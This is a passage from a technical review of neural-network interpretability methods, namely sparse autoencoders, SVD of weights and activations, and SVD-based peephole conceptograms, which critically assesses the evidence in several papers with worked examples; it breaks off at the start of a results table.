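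A method can also be stable and wrong, since a program that always returned the same arbitrary directions would get a perfect stability score. Fel and colleagues therefore tested whether the directions matched those that the classifiers' final layers use to score classes. With 32,000 features on a ResNet-50, the average best match was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version and 0.31 for TopK, where 1 is perfect. This test gives better evidence than stability that the directions are related to the network's output. But it covers only directions for whole classes, so it provides little evidence about whether the features for parts or textures are right.

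The archetypal features of DINOv2 included one for the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not to their customers. No one had to list these concepts in advance, which is a clear advantage over Network Dissection.

### Features that split or absorb each other

A small autoencoder might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for different breeds. Researchers call this splitting. Neither version is wrong, but the number of features someone reports for a network depends partly on the autoencoder size they chose.

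Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a case in which one feature responds to words that start with L and another to the word "lion". The first feature may then stay inactive on "lion".

The training objective encourages this. Suppose the network represents "starts with L" and "is a lion" by two perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "lion" activates both at strength 1. An autoencoder could use one feature for each direction, with a total strength of 2, or a single lion feature that points halfway between them, with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty and one fewer active feature.

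The general feature now has an exception that isn't clear from its name. If an engineer removed "starts with L" to test whether the network needs the first letter, that information would still be present for "lion". More training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, autoencoders trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference.

### High scores on random networks

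A feature can match its description even if it doesn't reflect something the network learned. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on random versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They also tested the models before any training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

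A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions. For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored near chance. The trained version had an advantage in smaller models.

This resembles guided backpropagation's failure on the randomisation test for heatmaps, but it means something different. Here, each network had its own autoencoder, with its own features. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so a feature for the word "the" could correctly describe that network. The features aren't wrong just because the description scores failed to distinguish learned features from simple ones.

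Another measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things, while features in the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess transformers, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

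Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched normal autoencoders, explaining 79% of the variance compared with their 85%, and its descriptions scored 0.88 compared with 0.90. The researchers conclude that current tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

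But soft-frozen directions aren't random, because the decoder can still learn a good deal. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to it, which is not far below the 0.7 that counts as a match in the studies of different seeds.

The versions with truly random parts did worse on reconstruction, at 58% with a random decoder and 60% with a random encoder. They did surprisingly well at sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a profession or a language. Accuracy with a random decoder was 0.70, the same as for the normal autoencoder. With 73,728 features, one is likely to match a given concept by chance. The paper therefore gives good reason to doubt probing scores, but weaker reason to think that training an autoencoder achieves nothing.

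### Changing features to see what happens

The best evidence for autoencoders comes from experiments that change features and measure the effect on the network. In one test, RAVEL, a model processes a statement about Paris. The researchers set some of the features for "Paris" to their values for "Tokyo" and put the reconstructed activation back into the model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

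Learned features gave better control than random ones. A normal BatchTopK autoencoder scored between 0.72 and 0.74 when it had at least 160 active features. The score was between 0.57 and 0.62 with a random decoder, and 0.63 with a random encoder and 160 active features. The soft-frozen version did at least as well as the normal one, reaching 0.78 with 320 active features.

RAVEL tests groups of features selected for transfer by a training procedure, so a group can work even if the names of its members are wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar with a test that removes features related to one class and checks that the model's representation of other classes doesn't change. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens did almost as well as the reference, even though the BatchTopK version shared only 2.2% of its features with the reference under the strict matching rule. Successful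 interventions show that the features are useful for changing the model, but not that they are the only features that would work or that the model itself divides its activations this way.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find kinds of text on which one language model performs better than another. The autoencoder's input combines a representation of each word with the probabilities that the models gave it. An auditor could test any difference it finds on new text, so it matters little whether an autoencoder trained with another seed would find different ones. But this method compares what the models do and doesn't explain the computation inside them.

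To explain that computation, a researcher has to connect the features to the network's weights. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) note in *Weight-based Decomposition* that autoencoders learn from activations on a particular dataset, which leaves open how the features behave on unfamiliar inputs. They instead find directions by factorising the weights, which needs no dataset.

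## What do the singular vectors of a network reveal, and what do they leave out?

SVD is the standard way to factorise a weight matrix, and it needs no dataset, training or random seed. It finds the input directions that a layer stretches most and the output direction that each one maps to. Researchers also apply SVD to a layer's activations over many inputs, and to the linear function that a ReLU network computes around a single input. These three uses of SVD can give very different directions for the same network. In all of them, a large singular value does not reliably show that a direction matters for a particular prediction.

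### A close approximation with the wrong answer

The first layer of the small network from earlier sections has a weight matrix W with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). WᵀW has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5. The singular values of W are their square roots, about 6.71 and 2.24. For the input x = (2, −1), the two directions work out as follows:

| | First direction | Second direction |
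|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 6.71 | 2.24 |
| Input direction | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Output direction | (1, 3)/√10 | (3, −1)/√10 |
| How far x extends along the input direction | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Part of the hidden vector | (1.5, 4.5) | (4.5, −1.5) |
| Part of the network's output | −3 | 6 |

The second direction's singular value is a third of the first's, but x extends three times as far along the second direction. Both parts of the hidden vector therefore have the same length, 4.74. They add up to (6, 3), and the outputs add up to 3.

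Keeping only the first singular direction preserves 90% of W, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to W. But the hidden activations would be 1.5 and 4.5, and the output would be −3 instead of 3. The truncated network can't give any input a positive score, because its second hidden activation is always three times the first.

This happens because the last layer subtracts the second hidden activation from the first. W contains no information about that subtraction, so an SVD of W can't take it into account. Researchers usually keep far more than one direction per layer, and the damage is rarely this bad.

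### Weights of image classifiers

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, so applying SVD requires unfolding them into a matrix first. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* puts each filter in its own row. If the layer has d filters, each covering k × k positions in c channels, the matrix is d × ck². Each right singular vector is then itself a filter, and sliding it over the layer's input maps where that direction is present.

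Another option is to write the layer as a single matrix that acts on the whole image. For most layers of VGG-16, that matrix has millions of singular values, compared with 64 to 512 for the unfolded filters. To choose between them, the paper used a measure based on how the singular values are distributed, which earlier work had linked to a network's test accuracy. The measure predicted accuracy considerably better when it was computed from the unfolded filters. This supports unfolding the filters that way, but it doesn't show what any singular vector means.

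To find what a direction means, the paper multiplies its singular value by how far the patches of an image extend along it, then averages over the image. It links a direction to a class if this average is high for most of the class's images, usually at least 75%, and groups directions that share the same classes. A person then examines example images, along with pictures optimised to produce a strong response. In one layer of a digit classifier, ten directions fell into four groups, one of them common to all ten digits. One direction responded most strongly where black lay just to the left of a white stroke. In a middle layer of a VGG-16, the optimised pictures for living things had softer edges than those for vehicles.

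These interpretations were made by eye. The paper warns that optimising an average over all positions can spread a response across the picture, so it also shows real images.

*Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) connects the directions of neighbouring layers, measuring the strength of each connection by the squared inner product between an output direction of one layer and an input direction of the next. For two random directions in n dimensions, this averages 1/n, so a value well above that is unlikely to be chance. In the small network, the last layer has one input direction, (1, −1)/√2. Its connection strength is 0.2 with the first direction of W and 0.8 with the second, so the graph correctly shows that the weaker direction is better aligned with the output.

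In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 40 units, training produced strong connections among the directions with large singular values. The other directions looked randomly connected, and removing them changed test accuracy by only about 1%. Test accuracy can hide changes to individual predictions, because newly misclassified images can offset newly correct ones.

Meller and Berkouk also found that the strongest directions of consecutive layers form a chain in VGG networks trained on ImageNet. The chain's activation maps seemed to outline the main object in an image. To check this, they compared the maps for 1,000 photographs with the output of a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. At the layer they report in detail, the strongest direction matched the edges significantly better than any other leading direction. This is stronger evidence than looking at the maps, since the comparison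 could have failed. But it shows only what the direction responds to, and the network might make little use of outlines when it picks a class.

### Directions inside a language model

An attention head in a transformer has one combined matrix that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. In a language model, multiplying an output direction of the second matrix by the model's final weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens suggest a name for the direction. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, credit Millidge and Black (2022) with showing that these tokens often form recognisable groups and that people can edit the corresponding directions. They also cite Xue and Andrzejak (2026), who present SVD as a fast interpretation method and treat each pair of singular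 vectors as a detector and an effector.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested which directions GPT-2 Small, an early language model, needs for three simple tasks. They factorised the matrices in every attention head and fully connected block and gave each direction a mask, a number from 0 to 1 that scales it. They then used gradient descent to adjust the masks, keeping the model's predictions close to the originals with as few directions as possible. A masked direction dropped to zero in the matrices that direct attention, and elsewhere took its value from an altered prompt with a different correct answer.

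| Task | Directions kept | Exact match | Accuracy with masks | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name who receives something | 8.7% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Continue with a later year | 4.8% | 0.33 | not given | not given |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss on the last two tasks as minimal. That is fair for pronouns, but an exact match of 0.33 for years is low. A different year may still be correct, since many years are valid answers, but the directions they kept don't reliably reproduce the model's own choices.

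In the pronoun task, a direction can have a large singular value without helping. One direction in layer 11 promotes words like "her" and "herself" and has a singular value of 22.07, the largest of the listed gender and number directions. But the head's input extends almost equally far along it whether the sentence is about a man (0.755 on average) or a woman (0.774), and the direction's mask fell to almost zero. Another "her" direction has a singular value of only 9.15, but the input along it averaged −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, and its mask stayed at 1.

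The stronger direction affects the output even though its mask is almost zero. It pushes towards feminine words in both kinds of sentence, and swapping in its value from an altered prompt hardly changes that push. The masks identify directions that help the model tell the two cases apart. Setting the direction to zero would be a different test.

What a direction responds to can also mislead readers about its importance. In the task with years, one direction of an attention head attended most to the relevant year in 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask was about 0.00003. Its attention pattern made it look important, but the model could do without it, perhaps because other directions in the same head do much the same thing.

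To test whether the pronoun directions affect predictions, Ahmad and colleagues replaced their values with averages from sentences about the other gender. At normal strength, this turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". At twice that strength, the figures were 100% and 67.0%, and at five times, both were 100%. The paper's claim of flipping pronouns perfectly therefore depends on amplifying the directions well beyond their usual values. The researchers also added the change after the last layer, so the test measures what the directions contribute directly to the token scores and leaves out any effect through later layers.

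### Naming directions in CLIP

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) presents SITH, a method for naming singular vectors in the image half of CLIP, the model trained to match pictures with text. SITH factorises the matrix that determines what each attention head copies, which gives 64 directions per head in the model the researchers studied. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so they can compare a direction with the vectors for words and phrases in a large dictionary.

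SITH first picks the phrase closest to the direction and subtracts its contribution. It then repeats this with what is left, favoring phrases that resemble those already chosen, and usually stops after five. The phrases for one direction included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Those for another included "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that this direction represents pairs.

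Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of each list of phrases from 1 to 5. These ratings partly reflect the method's design, because the extra credit makes the phrases similar whatever the direction represents. Two other checks are more informative. Even 50 phrases couldn't perfectly rebuild some directions, but replacing the original directions with the rebuilt ones hardly changed CLIP's accuracy at classifying images.

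The best evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on backgrounds that often don't match their habitats. A language model read the phrase lists and identified directions related to backgrounds, and the researchers set the corresponding singular values to zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered accuracy on the hardest group to 45.1%, while removing entire attention heads, chosen by an earlier method, raised it to 68.0%.

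The names therefore predicted the effect of removing the directions, which few tests of singular vectors have shown. Other edits achieved less. Strengthening directions related to a task improved accuracy on three image datasets by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. An attempt to remove unsafe concepts improved the retrieval of safe images for unsafe text queries only from 29.3% to 29.5%, while a version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

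The researchers also used SITH on the difference between CLIP's weights before and after further training on flowers, pets or birds. A language model judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the new subject. The pet data produced names such as "english bulldog". SVD can help describe what training changed, even when the weights have barely changed overall.

Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free because it finds and names the directions without running images through CLIP. But the names depend on a dictionary and CLIP's own text encoder, and the edits also depend on a language model's judgement.

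### Small pieces of a matrix

Manvi and Tajreen argue that factorising a whole weight matrix misses directions that matter on real text. Their alternative, tiled SVD, cuts the matrix into blocks of columns and factorises each block separately. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with Wikipedia text. For each output direction, they measured the share of the layer output's squared length that lay along it, then subtracted the share for a random direction.

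The differences look large. For the output of the fully connected block in layer 6, tiled directions scored 0.107 and whole-matrix directions scored 0.016. For the output of the attention block in the same layer, tiled directions scored 0.346 and whole-matrix directions scored 0.097.

But these figures are averages over directions, which puts whole-matrix SVD at a disadvantage. With the paper's default settings, the fully connected block has 36 directions. The directions from one SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the output's squared length can't add up to more than 1, and their average can't exceed 1/36, or 0.028. A score of 0.016 means that together they accounted for nearly 60% of the squared length. The attention block has eight directions and a maximum of 0.125, so its score of 0.097 is close to the best possible. Directions from different tiles can overlap, so the same part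 of the output can count toward the scores of several directions.

The comparison shows that individual tiled directions can be more prominent on real text, but not that a set of them captures more of the layer's output. Testing that would require rebuilding the outputs from equal numbers of tiled and whole-matrix directions and comparing the errors. Manvi and Tajreen rebuilt outputs from tiled directions, but they report a comparison with random directions instead of whole-matrix ones. They also don't claim to have found concepts that people can name.

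### Activations and the directions that inputs use

The singular values of a weight matrix depend on how much a layer stretches each direction, not on how often that direction appears in its inputs. If typical inputs to the small network extended ten times as far along its second direction as along its first, the second would contribute more than three times as much to the hidden vector as the first.

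An SVD of activations starts with what a layer produces on real inputs. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) puts the activations for each training image in one column of a matrix and factorises it. For a convolutional layer, it first averages each feature map. The resulting vectors show the directions in which the activations are large, but later layers may ignore those directions.

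Graziani and colleagues therefore rank directions by their contribution to a class score rather than by singular value. They multiply the activation along each direction by the gradient of the class score along it, as in the last row of the small network's table. For each direction, they average these products over the images of a class, subtract the average for all other classes and divide by the other classes' standard deviation. A high result means the direction contributes much more to the score for, say, "zebra" on pictures of zebras than on other pictures.

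Researchers used SVD to find directions in Inception V3, an image classifier, and interpreted each direction by looking at the images and regions that activated it. For zebras and bubbles, each direction had a single clear meaning. The direction for police vans responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws, so a direction that strongly affects a class score can still respond to unrelated things.

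To separate concepts mixed in one direction, Graziani and colleagues use the clustering procedure that O'Mahony and colleagues applied to single units. It split the police van direction into one for the graphics of the police logo and another for dog fur. Graziani and colleagues report that people found most of the resulting concepts easy to understand. But SVD only suggested where to look for these concepts. Their final vectors are averages of clusters, which aren't singular vectors and don't have to be perpendicular.

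The researchers also use the directions to find unusual training images, such as those with wrong labels or misleading cues. They flag images that lie far from the rest along a direction, and a person inspects them. This works even if nobody can say what the direction represents.

### The linear function around one input

When both hidden units are active, the small network computes −x₁ − 5x₂. Any ReLU network similarly reduces to a matrix and a constant once the input determines which units are active. In *SpecXAI*, Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) factorise that matrix, which combines the weights of all the layers involved.

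For a single class score, SVD adds nothing to earlier methods. The matrix has one row, so its only singular direction with a nonzero value is the gradient's. In the small network, this direction is (−1, −5)/√26. Multiplying it by its singular value and the input gives gradient times input, the same result as LRP's basic rule. SVD becomes useful when the matrix has many outputs, such as all the activations of a hidden layer, because it can then split the computation into several parts.

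Druc and colleagues computed singular vectors for AlexNet and VGG-11 and drew each one as a heatmap by multiplying it by the input. The strongest vectors mostly highlighted the main object. When the researchers instead ranked the vectors by how much they contributed to the predicted class, noisier ones that had ranked lower by strength moved to the top.

A network trained to reproduce pictures of rotated squares shows how far the two orders can differ. For one picture, the first singular vector had a coefficient of 5 and the second had a coefficient of 25, while all the others were far below 1. That network had no biases. When Druc and colleagues trained another one with biases, the constant term produced most of the square and the singular vectors only corrected its edges, so an explanation that showed only the singular vectors would have left out most of the picture.

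Druc and colleagues also compared their heatmaps with those of LRP, Grad-CAM and other methods on three ImageNet photographs. The heatmaps from LRP and the gradient methods looked much like those from the singular vectors of the layer before the output, while Grad-CAM's were coarser. At the last convolutional layer, the singular vectors highlighted separate parts of some objects, such as a bird's wattle and plumage. Druc and colleagues present this as the method's main advantage, since an ordinary heatmap merges the parts. But the comparison is only visual, without scores or ablations, so it doesn't establish whether their heatmaps are more faithful.

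The method can also link explanations of different inputs. For a network trained on car shapes, the researchers compared the leading singular vectors for many cars and found that the first was similar across much of the dataset, which gives some evidence of a general rule. But each matrix applies only while the same units are on. For the input (1, −1), the second hidden unit of the small network switches off and the score becomes 3x₁, so the direction changes from (−1, −5)/√26 to (1, 0).

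### Why singular vectors don't have to match features

SVD's directions are always perpendicular, but the features a network uses may not be. SVD can miss even perpendicular features. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to lamps and another that responds to beds, and the network is given three photographs: one with a lamp, one with a bed and one with both. The activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with singular values of 1.73 and 1. Neither vector isolates lamps or beds, because the first adds the two units' activations and the second subtracts one from the other.

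These are the same mixtures that a 45-degree rotation produced in the section on Network Dissection. The original units had clear meanings, and SVD mixed them because lamps and beds sometimes appear together. Subtracting the average activation first would give the same two directions in the opposite order.

SVD also gives a limited number of directions, because a matrix can't have more nonzero singular values than it has rows or columns. The limit can be much lower. In GPT-2 Small, each head's query-key matrix has 768 rows and columns before Ahmad and colleagues add the biases, but it yields only 64 directions. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, some singular vectors have to combine several features.

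SVD gives no unique directions when singular values are equal, as in the example with wheels, fur and snow. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* assumes that this doesn't happen and reports that exact ties haven't appeared in practice. Near ties can cause just as much trouble. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the two axes. Changing each entry by 0.005 gives the matrix with rows (1.005, 0.005) and (0.005, 1.005), which has the same singular values but singular vectors at 45 degrees to the axes. A little more training could therefore change a direction's label while barely changing the layer's behaviour.

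The sign of a direction is also arbitrary, since reversing both the input and output directions leaves the matrix unchanged. This makes directions harder to label. In GPT-2 Small, one direction that promotes "he" and "his" had an average value of 0.115 in sentences about men and −0.453 in sentences about women. Its larger effect is to suppress "he" in sentences about women, which the label "he" doesn't convey.

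ReLU then mixes directions that SVD has separated. The input (1, −1) lies entirely along the second input direction of the small network, so W turns it into (3, −1), which lies entirely along the second output direction. ReLU changes this to (3, 0), which has a component of 2.85 along the second output direction and 0.95 along the first.

*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* cites a result that favours large singular values, because ReLU weakens signals and mostly those along the strongest directions survive. This is only a tendency. In the example, the input (1, −1) has no component along the strongest direction and still scores 3.

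Meller and Berkouk acknowledge that their graph omits ReLU and can't be used to calculate the network's output. The graph would look the same if the nonlinear function acted along any other set of perpendicular axes, although the network would behave differently. The graph's connections show which directions line up between layers, but researchers need activations or ablations to measure how much signal gets through.

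### Choosing directions by what they do

Most of these problems concern how singular vectors are ordered and named, and supporters of SVD can reply that researchers don't have to rely on singular values alone. Graziani and colleagues rank directions with gradients. Ahmad and colleagues learn which directions to keep, and report that these matched GPT-2's predictions much better than the strongest directions or random ones did.

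On the small network, gradients give the second direction a score of 6 and the first −3, so the second correctly ranks higher. Removing the second direction changes the output from 3 to −3, which matches the drop of 6 that the gradient predicts. Removing the first should raise the output by 3, to 6, but it rises by only half that, to 4.5, because the second hidden unit would fall to −1.5 and ReLU stops it at zero.

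These repairs remove some of SVD's advantages. Graziani and colleagues' ranking needs labelled images. Ahmad and colleagues' masks need one or two thousand training prompts, altered versions of those prompts and gradient descent. The masks also depend on the task, so a direction with a mask of zero for one task might be essential for another. A person can still verify the factorisation, but a fitted procedure now selects the directions, much as training determines an autoencoder's features.

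Better selection also can't help if the right direction isn't among the singular vectors. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a mask can only scale a singular vector, not rotate it. When both hidden units of the small network are active, its output depends on the input through −x₁ − 5x₂. The direction (1, 5) lies between the two singular vectors of W, so a mask has to keep both to preserve the output. Factorising the local linear function gives that direction, but the same direction would be wrong for the input (1, −1), where only x₁ affects the score.

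## Can SVD and clustering show how a single prediction forms, layer by layer?

Singular vectors describe a layer's weights but don't show what the layer does with a particular image. Manovi, Capelli and colleagues (2024) proposed a "peephole" method to connect the two in *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers*. The method measures how far a layer's input extends along the leading singular vectors, finds training images with similar measurements, and reports which classes those images belonged to. Repeating this at many layers gives a table of class probabilities for one image, with a column for each layer.

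The table helps detect some corrupted and manipulated images. It is much weaker evidence of how the network reached its prediction, because the method computes each column separately and the experiments don't test whether the network uses what a column shows.

### From a layer's input to class probabilities

Manovi's thesis describes the current version. It has six steps for each layer:

1. Join the biases to the weight matrix as an extra column, A = [W | b], and add a 1 to the end of the layer's input, so that multiplying the two gives Wx + b.
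2. Compute the SVD of A and keep the first k right singular vectors.
3. Measure how far the input extends along each of these vectors. The k measurements form the corevector.
4. Compute corevectors for the training images, rescale each measurement to have mean 0 and variance 1, and sort the corevectors into clusters. The usual tool is a Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud and gives every corevector a probability of belonging to each one.
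5. For each cluster, work out what fraction of its training images belongs to each class.
6. For a new image, average these fractions, weighted by the image's cluster probabilities. The result is the peephole.

The small network from earlier sections has no biases, so A equals W. The input (2, −1) has the corevector (0.71, 2.12). With k = 1, the corevector would be just 0.71, which leaves out the direction that produces the network's positive score.

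Suppose a layer has two clusters and the classes are dog, wolf and fox. In the first cluster, the class fractions are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and in the second they are (0.10, 0.20, 0.70). A new image belongs to the first cluster with probability 0.7 and to the second with probability 0.3. Its peephole is:

- dog: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59
- wolf: 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.165
- fox: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.245

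The 0.59 describes the training images in the clusters this image resembles. It doesn't mean that dog features supplied 59% of the network's score. The dog value can't exceed 0.80 at this layer, however confident the network is, because dogs make up at most 80% of either cluster.

The method uses singular values only to choose which directions to keep. After the rescaling in step 4, the weakest direction kept can affect the clusters as much as the strongest.

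In step 5, Manovi counts the labels in the dataset, while Barrancos counts the labels the network assigned. If a network labels every wolf in snow as a husky, only the second version reflects that error, so it is better suited to explaining the network. The two versions will be nearly the same if the network classifies almost all its training images correctly.

### Convolutions as one large matrix

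Barrancos turns a convolutional layer into a single large matrix that acts on the whole image, which is one of the two methods described in the previous section. For a row of three pixels and a filter with weights 2 and 1, the matrix has the rows (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Each row applies the filter one position further along, and the last row wraps around to the first pixel. A real layer needs such a block for every pair of input and output channels. Most networks pad the edges of an image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the matrix doesn't match their layers exactly at the borders.

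The singular values of this small matrix are 3, 1.73 and 1.73. The first right singular vector is (1, 1, 1)/√3, which measures overall brightness. The other two singular values are equal, so SVD doesn't determine their vectors uniquely. Larger images have the same problem, because wrapping turns the singular vectors into waves that extend over the whole image, and nearly all of them come in pairs with equal singular values.

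An image's component along one of these waves depends on where its light and dark parts are. Moving a dog sideways therefore changes the corevector, even though the same filters still respond to the dog. So clusters in early layers may group images partly by where objects appear.

Barrancos preferred the large matrix to one with a row for each filter because the large matrix allows corevectors of any length, which makes clustering easier. In Manovi's experiments, the corevector for VGG16's last convolutional layer reduces the layer's input from 100,352 numbers to 377.

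### Reading a conceptogram

Barrancos places the peepholes from successive layers side by side, with a row for each class, and calls the result a conceptogram. Manovi uses that name only when the rows are concepts such as "fur" or "wheel", and calls the version with a row for each class a classification map.

The rows in both theses' image experiments are classes or groups of classes, so the "concepts" are labels that people supplied. To add a row for wheels, someone would have to mark which training images contain wheels. Network Dissection needs similar labels, but with the wheels outlined as well.

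One of Manovi's maps is for an image of a sunflower that the vision transformer ViT-B16 classified correctly. The "sunflower" row gets stronger with depth, and a fainter trail runs along the "bee" row. Manovi suggests that the network learned this association from photographs of insects on flowers. That is plausible, but the map shows only that the image's clusters also contained training pictures of bees. This overlap could come from the flowers in those pictures, or just from the colour yellow. Recolouring the petals and recomputing the map would help distinguish these explanations.

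Other maps compare three pairs of correct and incorrect predictions by a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, with each pair matched by the network's confidence. In the most confident pair, both maps end with one dominant class, and Manovi describes the build-up in the incorrect case as less orderly. Six examples can't establish a pattern, especially when the person describing them already knows which predictions are correct. A better test would ask people to identify the incorrect predictions from unlabelled maps.

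These CIFAR-10 maps are also less specific to each image than they look. They use k-means, which assigns every image to exactly one cluster. The earliest layer in the maps has at most 32 clusters, so it can produce at most 32 different columns for the 10,000 test images.

Some of the narrowing towards the correct class comes from tuning. For CIFAR-100, Manovi chose the number of directions and clusters by checking whether the correct class was among the highest values in the peephole. The check was looser for early layers and stricter for later ones, so it favoured settings that make the maps narrow with depth. Tuning can't create class information that a layer lacks, so the trend is probably real, but it may look neater than it would with other reasonable settings.

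A conceptogram also doesn't show how one layer leads to the next. Each column has its own directions, clusters and class fractions. If "dog" rises from 0.2 in one layer to 0.6 in the next, the conceptogram doesn't show which features caused the rise, or whether the second layer used the information that produced the 0.2. An early layer might separate green pictures from the rest, which would raise the value for "frog" even if later layers don't use colour.

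### The consistency score

To turn a map into a single number, Manovi first builds a prototype for each class. This is the average map of training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. The consistency score compares a new image's map P with the prototype Q for the class the network predicted:

s = Σ PᵢⱼQᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Pᵢⱼ²) · √(Σ Qᵢⱼ²))

The sums run over every class i and layer j. A score of 1 means the two maps have the same pattern.

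Suppose there are two classes and two layers, and the prototype for the first class is (0.6, 0.4) at the early layer and (0.9, 0.1) at the late one. An image with peepholes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.99. If its late peephole were (0.2, 0.8) instead, it would score 0.60.

The score measures whether each layer looks typical for the predicted class. It ignores the order of the layers, because shuffling the columns of both maps in the same way doesn't change the result. So it doesn't measure whether the layers follow from one another, although Manovi describes it as a measure of how coherently evidence develops through the network.

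The formula also gives more weight to layers with concentrated peepholes. With 100 classes, two columns that spread their probability evenly add 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 to the sum at the top. Two columns that put all their probability on the same class add 1. Early layers tend to have more spread-out peepholes, so the score mostly reflects the later layers. (Where the thesis discusses computing costs, it describes a different version that compares each layer separately and then combines the results. That version could weight layers more evenly.)

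The thesis gives conflicting scores for one of its main examples, an image altered imperceptibly by a method called PGD to fool the network. In the main text, the consistency score falls from about 0.86 for the original image to 0.28 for the altered one. In the appendix, which is supposed to give the same example in more detail, it falls from 0.91 to 0.72, a moderate drop rather than a collapse. Since 0.28 and 0.72 add up to 1, one of them may have been subtracted from 1 by mistake.

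### Nine directions for ten classes

The first experiments used VGG8b, a smaller relative of VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing. Manovi and colleagues replaced the second-to-last layer with its rank-9 approximation, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1% on both datasets. Manovi's thesis states that this keeps 9 of 1,024 directions, but it also describes the layer as having only 512 units. Either way, the approximation keeps less than 2% of the directions.

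The thesis presents this as evidence that the first few singular directions capture meaningful structure. The number of classes may be a simpler explanation. Only one layer follows the replaced layer, and it computes ten class scores. The prediction depends only on the differences between these scores, and nine differences determine all the rest, so the predicted class depends on at most nine independent directions in the final layer's input.

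Manovi also cites work on neural collapse, a pattern in which the average activations of the classes become equally far apart late in training. Three such points form a triangle, which needs two dimensions, and ten need nine. A figure caption in the thesis also mentions the match with the number of classes. This doesn't prove that nine directions are required, because there is a ReLU between the two layers and a network could separate ten classes in fewer dimensions.

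If the number of classes explains how many directions a network needs, a network with 100 classes should need many more. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the tuning kept 50 to 53 directions in VGG16's three fully connected layers. These figures don't show whether the explanation is right, because the directions were selected for how well the clusters supported the correct class rather than how well the shortened layers preserved accuracy.

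Replacing the layer is the closest these experiments come to an ablation of the directions. It shows that VGG8b can classify images without the other directions in that layer. It doesn't show what any of the nine directions does, or whether nine directions chosen another way would work as well. It also doesn't test the clusters, which would require changing the directions that separate, say, the dog cluster from the cat cluster and checking whether the network's prediction changes accordingly.

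Manovi and colleagues also compared the network's prediction for each test image with the image's nearest cluster, using one cluster per class. The two agreed on most images and differed mainly on similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They agreed partly because the researchers chose the number of directions by checking how closely the clusters matched the true classes.

Another experiment gradually blended one image into another. As a sandal became a coat, the network's class probabilities switched abruptly at around 40–50% coat, while the probabilities from the clusters changed gradually. The thesis interprets this as earlier awareness of ambiguity. But any classifier's probabilities can be made smoother without changing its predictions. For example, two class scores of 10 and 5 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. Dividing both scores by 5 changes the probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269,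 but the classifier still predicts the first class.

### Wins and losses as an alarm

Manovi's largest experiments, on VGG16 and ViT-B16 trained on CIFAR-100, test whether the consistency score is lower when something is wrong. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen normal case scores higher than a randomly chosen problem case. Random guessing would give 0.5. "Softmax" is the network's confidence, measured as the probability it gives to its top class.

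| Test | VGG16: consistency | VGG16: softmax | VGG16: best other | ViT-B16: consistency | ViT-B16: softmax | ViT-B16: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
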